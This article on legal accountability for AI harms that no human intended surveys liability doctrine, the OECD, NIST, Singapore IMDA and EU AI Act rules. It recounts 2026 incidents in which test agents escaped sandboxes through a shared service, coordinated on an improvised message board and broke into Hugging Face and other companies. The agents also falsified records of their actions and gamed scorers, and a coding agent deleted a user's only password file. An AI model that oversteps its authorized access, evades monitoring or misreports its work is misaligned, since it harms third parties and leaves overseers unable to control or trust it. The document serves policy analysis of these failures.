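# Accountability and Liability for AI Behavior That No Human Intended

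## What counts as AI behavior no human intended, and the legal terms needed

Accountability and liability for AI behavior that no human intended is a problem in law, ethics and public policy. It arises when an AI system does harm that neither the company that trained it nor the people using it asked for, and the injured party, a court or a regulator tries to determine who is responsible. The rules they use mostly predate the technology. Judges and legislators developed them for careless drivers, faulty goods, dangerous animals and disobedient employees, and it is not obvious that they fit AI systems.

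Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent, which is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan, run programs and browse the web. An accountant tells the agent to finish a client's quarterly report by morning. Some of the figures are on a server owned by one of the client's suppliers, and the agent has no permission to access that server. The agent finds a password that one of the supplier's engineers left in a public file, logs in under her name, copies the figures and finishes the report. The supplier notices the login, shuts down the server for two days and loses $80,000 in investigators' fees and missed orders. Nobody at the firm or at the model's developer told the agent to use anyone's password. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) mentions a similar real event, in which an agent broke into an unaffiliated company during a security test to raise its score.

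### Four cases that look alike from outside

The supplier's records of the break-in would look much the same under several quite different stories.

If the accountant had told the agent to break in, that would have been misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally causes through an AI system. The agent may work exactly as its designers intended, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and the danger comes from the person giving the orders.

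Now suppose that the accountant asked only for the report, and that the firm's own list of accounts included the engineer's login by mistake. All the information available to the agent indicated that the password belonged to the firm. This is an ordinary error, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a mistake in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety plans. In their example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Their test is whether the system "knew" that its output would cause harm the developer did not intend. They use the word very broadly, more so than courts do when they ask what a defendant knew. A system counts as knowing if the reason for the harm is present in the system or its training, even if the model cannot put that reason into words.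 If the reason lies in surroundings the system had no information about, the harm is a mistake, as when a joke about death reaches a user who happens to be at a funeral.

In the story as first told, the accountant authorized the goal, but nobody authorized the means. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an action overeager if it goes beyond what the user's request explicitly or implicitly authorized and either changes something (a file, a running process, a network connection) or reads from a place the researchers had listed beforehand as sensitive. In one test, the researchers asked an agent in casual language to clean up a folder that held two junk files, some project notes and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted everything in the folder. The automatic check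 still recorded a success because the junk files were gone.

*SNARE* (2026) tested combinations of four agents and five models for the same failing in 10,000 runs, and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one task, the agents were asked only to move an old database to a new format, and all four copied live credentials into files on disk. The researchers designed the scenarios to draw out this behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work. But the results do show that an agent can overstep while completing a harmless request.

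In another version of the story, the agent finishes the report, keeps the password, and over the following weeks uses the supplier's server to run copies of itself. Nobody gave it that goal. Shah and colleagues trace such goals to two sources. One is specification gaming, where the developer's reward or training data encourages behavior the developer does not want. The other is goal misgeneralization, where several goals fit the training data equally well and the system learns one that leads to unintended behavior in new situations. In their hypothetical example, a coding system earns a reward each time human reviewers accept its work, so it can succeed either by writing good code or by slipping bad code past them. In 2025 Shah and colleagues had examples of goal misgeneralization but none in which it had produced a long-term goal, so there was much less evidence for this case than for unauthorized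 means.

Misaligned behavior is conduct by an AI system that pursues a goal, or uses a means, that its developer did not want, without a malicious user directing it. It includes both unauthorized means and unassigned goals. "Malfunction" is a broader term for any failure of a system to perform as it should, whatever the cause, including ordinary error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies possible loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliability, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the policy institute IISD.

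The cases can be hard to tell apart. "Finish it by morning, whatever it takes" is closer to permission than "finish it by morning". The definition in *Overeager Coding Agents* depends on what a request implicitly authorizes, which is what the two sides in a lawsuit would argue about.

### Why developers cannot write the behavior down in advance

A conventional program does what a programmer wrote, bugs included. Developers of AI models instead choose examples, an objective and a set of rewards, and an automatic process adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model until its outputs score well. No line of code specifies what the model should do when it reaches a locked server. Hilbert compares the developer to a maker of dice, who chooses the shape and the balance but not the roll. The objective is also hard to state correctly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus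 2026* warns that a small error in it can lead to conduct that nobody planned, even when the objective only has to capture the fixed and clear wishes of a single person. For example, a chatbot trained to win users' approval may learn to pander to their opinions. The developer of the accounting agent may have rewarded finished tasks, in which case a report finished with a stolen password would still have earned the reward.

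Testing catches some of this behavior. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that tests sample particular tasks under particular conditions, and may leave out the tools, users and permissions that shape behavior elsewhere. A developer could test the model on a thousand reports without ever giving it access to a stranger's password. A tester who knows that a model can break into a server still knows little about when it will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them. A developer can still expect some agents to overstep somewhere, but cannot list the occasions in advance.

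### Who decides what in the value chain

The firm and the developer are two of several parties involved, and each party makes different decisions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes an AI value chain that runs from suppliers of data and computing power, through model developers, to the companies that adapt models or build them into applications. The chain ends with the deployer, the person or organization that uses the system under its own authority.

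| Who | What they decide | In the accounting case |
|---|---|---|
| Data and computing suppliers | The material and hardware available for training | Have never heard of the firm |
| Developer (a "model provider" in EU law) | The objective, training data, rewards and tests before release | Rewarded the model for finished tasks |
| Integrator (often a "system provider") | The tools, filters and other software around the model | Gave the agent a browser and a command line |
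| Deployer | The job, the accounts within reach, the supervision | The accounting firm |
| User | The request | The accountant |

One company may fill several of these roles, and its roles can change. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains.

Knowledge and control are divided among the companies in the supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that model providers generally have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers know the setting better. Companies share little of this knowledge, which *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes mainly to commercial confidentiality. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see, usually just past its own contractual partners.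 The accounting firm, whose contract is with the integrator, may not know how the model behaves when a login blocks its way, and the developer does not know which servers the firm's agent can reach.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. If the accounting firm were that business, it would be primarily responsible despite knowing the least about the model.

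### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

People often use these four words interchangeably. Responsibility has the loosest meaning. Someone is responsible for an outcome when their choices or role connect them to it in a way that matters. The supplier's engineer has some responsibility for the break-in because she left the password in public, though few would say she should pay for it.

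Accountability is a duty to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that accountability requires a sanction, and that the process should change future conduct as well as settle what has already happened. The accounting firm is accountable if its client can demand an explanation and switch firms. The agent would not be accountable even if it explained itself fluently, because it faces no consequences.

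Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer another sanction. If a court orders the firm to pay the $80,000, the firm is liable, whether or not anybody thinks badly of it.

Blame is the judgment that someone did wrong and deserves reproach, and people readily direct it at machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much blame the user and the AI each deserved. Just over fifty people read each version.

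- When the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 86.7 and the AI 47.4.
- When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, the AI scored 73.7 and the user 49.7.
- When the AI chose the goal as well, the scores barely moved, at 73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for the user.

These participants, then, judged cause mainly by who chose the means. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story in a further experiment, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm but did not see the AI as any less of one. These are small studies of an invented event, and they record what people think rather than what they ought to think. They still bear on law because judges and jurors often use common sense to decide what caused a harm. In the accounting case, common sense would put much of the blame on the AI, which has no money and cannot be sued.

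### The minimum of law

The supplier wants its $80,000 back, so it would bring a civil claim, in which the injured party sues, usually for money. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and seeks punishment, and it must normally prove a guilty state of mind. Because the supplier has no contract with the accounting firm, it would sue in tort, the branch of civil law that deals with wrongs other than broken contracts.

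A claim for negligence, meaning harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, has four elements. The first is a duty of care. The general rule, according to the online legal publication Lawfare, is that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty chiefly protects people's bodies and property. The second element is breach, which could mean that the firm gave the agent needlessly wide access or that the developer skipped an obvious test. The supplier must then prove causation, which means at least that the break-in would not have happened without that lapse, and finally damage. The claim could fail on the first element alone, because the supplier lost only money and, as *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out, negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

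Negligence is one form of fault-based liability. Fault means falling short of a standard of conduct, and it has degrees; Hilbert cites the scale used in American criminal law, which runs from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Strict liability does not require fault. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of a neighbor's pet tiger and rubble from blasting. Whoever keeps the tiger or sets off the dynamite must pay for the injury, however careful they were. Under a strict rule, the supplier would not have to prove breach but would still have to prove causation and damage. Whether any such rule applies to AI developers is unsettled. In Ramakrishnan's reading, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to them under existing American law.

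*Ex post* remedies, such as damages, come after the harm. *Ex ante* rules apply before it and include licenses, compulsory tests and limits on the permissions a company may give an agent. Where there are few such rules, accountability depends mostly on lawsuits, and *Law at the Speed of AI* treats California's case against OpenAI as a test of how well laws written for humans can provide it.

### Two questions

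Suppose everyone in the accounting case was careful. The developer tested the model thoroughly, the integrator restricted its tools, and the firm watched its logs, but the agent still took the password and the supplier lost $80,000. Do existing rules compensate the supplier only if a human was careless? In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that legal doctrines assume someone can trace a harmful act to a human, and that this assumption fails for systems that choose their own means toward goals people set. Hilbert disagrees, arguing that a chain of human decisions leads to every output of current systems and that courts already have the tools to follow it.

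The other question is whether assigning responsibility afterwards restrains such systems at all. A company pays the damages, so liability can affect the conduct of the agent that took the password only through changes people make to that agent. Liability may push the company to train, test and supervise more carefully, or it may, as Ramakrishnan fears, discourage the company from investigating and disclosing the risks.

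## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could redact non-public information from what they published.

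### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block hacking in its public products, to find out the most its models could do. It kept the agents in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the internet and the rest of the company's network. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and nearly all the others on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

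The instructions told each agent to use one specific weakness and warned that any other route would fail. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the prescribed way. As the San Francisco broadcaster KQED put it in July, OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

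### Two months of warnings

The events began in training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working separately. By May 26, some of them had reached the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access.

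On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and to the message board. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) singled out this decision. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic caused an outage of the service. On July 5, staff investigated, found the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI paused some tests. Engineers rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on July 7.

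OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know about the message board at that point or did not see what it meant. But the staff on call had traced it on June 27. The company admits that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes much further, alleging that the company "ignored or missed" the signs and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI calls the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". So the two sides mostly agree on the warnings but disagree about what a company should have concluded from them.

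### The intrusion and its discovery

On July 8, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected passwords to other systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the message board in those days and about 700 in the attack. The attorney general's complaint puts the number of agents in the hundreds and the length of the attack at about two and a half days.

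Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on July 13. When it announced the attack on July 16, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose model it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside the company's systems, which staff linked to ExploitGym. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

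The attorney general gives a different account, alleging that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's own alert started its inquiry, and Hugging Face's records helped link the agents to the break-in. Both accounts agree that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

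According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists targets in the complaint besides Hugging Face, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident it knows of, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many were serious. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

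### What the agents wrote about the rules

These models write out their reasoning as they work, and the developer can read it afterwards. Wijk and colleagues ran automated checks on between 10 and 30 transcripts. They found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was not intended, and they found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

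Such reservations rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent described the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When a third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, a fourth vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered reporting the activity to a human, but none that had done so.

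This evidence is weaker because the researchers delegated most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The researchers warn that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have described that agent too charitably. If so, it is more likely to have missed admissions than to have invented them.

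### Anthropic's incidents, and Meta's and Google's

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, and in September it added a fourth, which had happened in January. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The prompts told the model it was in a simulation without internet access and didn't state which systems were in bounds. But a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

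- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It recognized that the company was real and assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, having concluded that it was working in a replica of the entire internet. When it realized that the internet was real, it stopped.
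- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that judgment in its September alignment assessment, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more readily that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without what came before it were also much more likely to read it as real.

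Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue. It found no coordination between agents, no attempts to escape oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. The internal research model may have stopped only by luck, since it went on attacking in most reruns.

The correction is a reason for caution about the OpenAI transcripts too, since a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives it. But there is less reason to suspect bias when a model writes "This is out of scope" than when it writes "This is only a simulation", because only the second would help justify an attack the model was going to make anyway.

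In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI has reported two further incidents at outside testing firms. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). By August, METR had documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents defied users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

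### Who decided what

Courts and regulators will have to separate the choices people made from those that appear only in the models' output. Here, a model's "decision" means only that it took a course of action that no human instruction called for.

People decided:

- to train the research model for persistence, using automatic rewards that sometimes paid out for cheating (one agent earned a reward by copying the hidden program it was supposed to recreate)
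- to run hacking tests without the usual safeguards, in sandboxes that shared a service and a set of credentials
- to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days, on a test with many impossible tasks
- to concentrate the monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research tests
- to let the test continue on June 27, and to restart testing on July 7
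- in Anthropic's case, to use prompts that set no limits on where the model could look for the answer

Models decided:

- to look for a way around an impossible task when they could have given up
- to share tools and stolen credentials, and to assign one another work
- to attack Hugging Face, and to continue after writing that this was out of bounds
- to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts, while developing ways to fool the automatic scorer
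- in Anthropic's cases, to treat real companies as part of an exercise

Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target, but the conditions people chose seem to have mattered a great deal. When OpenAI later tested how often a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

### Their own goals, or forbidden means?

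The agents mostly used forbidden means to try to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking access to the program that would score their answers, or information about it. This is a case of specification gaming, because the agents pursued a passing score rather than the skill the test was supposed to measure.

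The agents did not need Hugging Face to get the score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

The same classification found a wish to help other agents in 21 of the 100, which fits less neatly with the rest of the record. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One agreed to a trial that would almost certainly ruin its own task, after another had asked whether it accepted "permadeath". OpenAI had not instructed the agents to make these sacrifices. It traces the collaboration to training in which agents did better by working together through an official tool, and believes the habit carried over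 to channels they improvised. If that is right, the agents had learned an aim that nobody assigned them for this test, though it still served the goal of passing.

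## How accountability principles trace harm to people

No person ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, but the main accountability principles for AI do not require that anyone did. Under these principles, the people who built the system, deployed it or were supposed to monitor it are answerable. It is less clear whether they are answerable because they did something wrong or simply because of their role.

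### Three sets of principles

The oldest of the three is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) from the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment that is not legally binding. Principle 1.5 makes "AI actors" accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems", according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. An AI actor is anyone who plays an active part in a system's life, from planning to retirement.

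This wording ties accountability to how the system works, whether or not anybody was careless. If the accounting firm's agent logs in with a stranger's password, it has not functioned properly. The firm, the integrator and the developer then each have something to explain, even if all of them took every precaution. The phrase about the state of the art weakens this link. A developer could reply that nobody yet knows how to train an agent that never oversteps, and that its own agent was as good as anyone's. An inquiry that accepts this reply is again judging the developer's conduct instead of how the agent worked.

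The 2024 revision moved traceability into the accountability principle. AI actors should track "datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", so that someone can later analyze what the system did. Under the revision, people should also be able to override, repair or shut down systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour". That phrase comes closest to describing misaligned behavior, because it applies even when no user misused the system and no developer made a mistake.

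In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST treats "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI because "accountability presupposes transparency". It wants information available on everything from design decisions and training data to how and when deployment and use decisions were made, "and by whom". So NIST wants a record of human decisions above all. It treats why a system produced a given output as a separate matter, which it calls interpretability. Good logs would show that the accounting agent took the password. Perhaps nobody can explain why the model did so when it could have stopped and asked, but people can be accountable in NIST's sense without that explanation.

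Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents. It launched the framework in January and expanded it in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA says that the organizations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them "remain accountable for the agents' actions". It makes no exception for actions they did not want, and it lists "unauthorised actions", those outside an agent's permitted scope, among the risks that a deployer should expect.

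To make tracing easier, IMDA recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, which the organization ties to a human user, a department or "a supervising agent". If it is tied to a supervising agent, somebody must still answer for that supervisor. IMDA also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves. That rule would not have protected the supplier in the accounting case, because the agent found the password in a public file and needed no permission from the firm to use it.

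### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it gives each company a role that carries duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A company that hires others to write all the code is still the provider if its name is on the product. The Act does not count people who use a system for personal purposes as deployers.

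These roles can move. The European Commission's text of *Article 25* covers high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or as safety components of regulated products. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which means a change that the original provider's assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose
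- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose the accounting firm starts using its agent to rank job applicants. Changing the agent's purpose to a high-risk one makes the firm the provider, even though it has never trained a model. The integrator that sold the agent stops being the provider of that particular system. Under an amendment of July 2026, the integrator must give the firm technical documentation and access for testing, and must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", though it cannot disclose failure modes it has not discovered. The integrator owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The firm would then have a provider's duties without the knowledge to carry them out.

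The firm is the provider because of what it did with the system, whether or not it was careless or anything went wrong. The borderline cases are still unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think-tank report from June 2026, stresses how often AI systems change and says the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on value-chain responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification.

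### Reporting a serious incident

The provider must also report serious incidents. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. It must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure.

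So the duty to report depends on causation and harm, not on how careful the provider was. If the firm's agent started marking down older applicants, the firm would probably have to report it, however thoroughly it had tested the agent. No one has to ask what went wrong until after the report. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model straight away might stop the behavior but could also destroy the evidence.

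The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and "clear accountability for providers" among the aims of the duty to report serious incidents. Article 73 takes effect on August 2, 2026, according to the *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the July amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Since Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, it is hard to see whom it binds before December 2027.

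Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. Under *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, they should report a serious incident even if it happens "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. But the developer must supply a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including "any failures or circumventions" of its safeguards. It must make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

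It is uncertain how far this duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research or prototyping before it places them on the market. That may exclude the research prototype behind most of the attack. But Recital 115 mentions incidents arising from the "development or use" of a model, and act legal reads the reporting commitments as covering a model's whole life. It is easier to argue that the duty covered the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

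### Following the password back

Tracing is easiest to see on the original accounting case, where the supplier wants to know who is behind the login.

1. The supplier's own log contains the engineer's name and a network address. If the address doesn't lead to the accounting firm, or the firm keeps no record of its agent's actions, the search stops here, as Hugging Face's at first did in July.
2. The firm's records connect the agent to the accountant who started it. They also contain her request, which was for a quarterly report by morning.
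3. Other records show who inside the firm allowed agents to do client work, who set this one's permissions and who was meant to be reading its logs.
4. The firm's contract leads to the integrator, which gave the agent a browser and a command line and decided what should trigger a warning.
5. The integrator's contract leads to the developer, whose training records show that it rewarded the model for finished tasks.

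Suppose every link holds. The supplier now has a list of perhaps a dozen people, each with a reasonable explanation. The accountant made an ordinary request. The firm's technical staff used the settings the integrator recommended, the integrator relied on the developer's tests, and the developer tested the model on a thousand reports without seeing it take a password. This is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm and each contribution can be too small or too ordinary to justify blaming anyone for the whole.

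IMDA warns that the number of parties involved in an agent's lifecycle ends up "diffusing accountability". Better records help establish who did what, but they don't concentrate responsibility and may spread it further, because a complete log identifies more people who played a part.

IMDA proposes dividing responsibilities in advance, through contracts between companies and assigned roles within them. It describes how the professional services firm PwC Singapore did this for a group of agents that draft research and analysis for internal reports. The "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, an engineering unit builds and monitors the system, and staff must check a draft before using it. These roles make it fairly clear whom to ask if a draft contains a false figure. If one of the agents broke into another company's server,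 the use case owner would presumably have to answer for it, but checking a draft would not reveal where its figures came from.

Dividing the work this way can also hide what the organization as a whole knows. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board before the leaders in charge of incident response understood why it mattered. They all worked for the same company, so a lack of contracts was not the problem.

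The AI Act deals with the problem of many hands more bluntly, by making one company the provider and giving it most of the duties, so a regulator knows which company to contact. But this does not settle how much of the supplier's loss that company should bear, or whether it did anything wrong.

### The presupposition argument

Critics of these regimes suspect that all this tracing rests on an assumption about what lies at the end of the trail. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

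1. Accountability and liability regimes attach responsibility to a human decision that fell short.
2. Misaligned behavior can occur although no human decision fell short.
3. So the regimes either miss such behavior or must invent a failing to explain it.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that human and machine contributions become so entangled that nobody can reliably separate them, a condition they call "unmappability". The presupposition argument is related, but it would hold even if tracing worked perfectly. In the accounting case, the supplier could learn exactly what everyone did and still find that nobody had done anything wrong.

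How much of the argument holds depends first on whether the regimes require a decision that fell short of some standard. The texts described so far differ on this.

| Text | Who must answer | Is a failing needed? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, Principle 1.5 | Every AI actor, according to role | No, though the "state of the art" may limit what each must answer for |
| NIST, "accountable and transparent" | AI actors, according to role | No, but the record should show who made which decisions, and how |
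| IMDA | Deploying organizations and human overseers | No |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Whoever counts as the provider | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider | Not for the duty to report; an investigation of what went wrong follows |
| Reporting template for general-purpose models | The model's developer | Not for the duty to report; the developer must then look for failed safeguards |

The first step is therefore mostly false as a description of these texts. The OECD, IMDA and Article 25 determine who is accountable without requiring anyone to find out what went wrong. Article 73 and the template do call for that inquiry, but only after the duty to report has arisen. None of the six texts gives the supplier its $80,000, however. It needs liability law for that, and the first step is more likely to be true there because a finding of fault often decides the case.

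Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that for a complex system in a complex environment it is "impractical, if not impossible" to list every acceptable behavior or every constraint. One of their examples is a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Afterwards, anyone can name a rule that would have prevented the purchase, such as a price limit on groceries. But the list of such rules is endless, so failing to write down a particular one is not obviously careless.

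Somebody may still have fallen short. A firm that can't list everything an agent must not do can still restrict what the agent is able to do. IMDA suggests refusing by default any new kind of action for which the organization has no approval policy. With that setting, the accounting agent would have stopped at the supplier's login page. But somebody would then have to approve many harmless actions, and IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent "becomes impractical at scale". A sensible firm will therefore leave its agents some freedom, which some of them will occasionally misuse.

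The 2026 break-ins are weak evidence that misaligned behavior occurs without any human failing, because OpenAI had weeks of warnings and Anthropic's incidents stemmed from a configuration error. A similar break-in may still happen one day to people who were careful.

If an AI system causes harm and no person was at fault, the victim may get nothing, or an investigator may find a fault because the process requires one. Investigators who must list failed safeguards will tend to find some, since after any break-in it is easy to describe a safeguard that would have stopped it. Mukherjee and Chang warn of moral "crumple zones", in which the person nearest to the machine absorbs the blame, however little control they had, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An obvious candidate is the employee who approves an agent's actions. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule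 an agent and how quickly they respond, because fast and constant approval can be a sign of rubber-stamping. Those figures help a firm improve its oversight, but after an incident they could also make a tired reviewer look like the cause of a harm that an alert one would have missed too.

### Releasing the system as a decision

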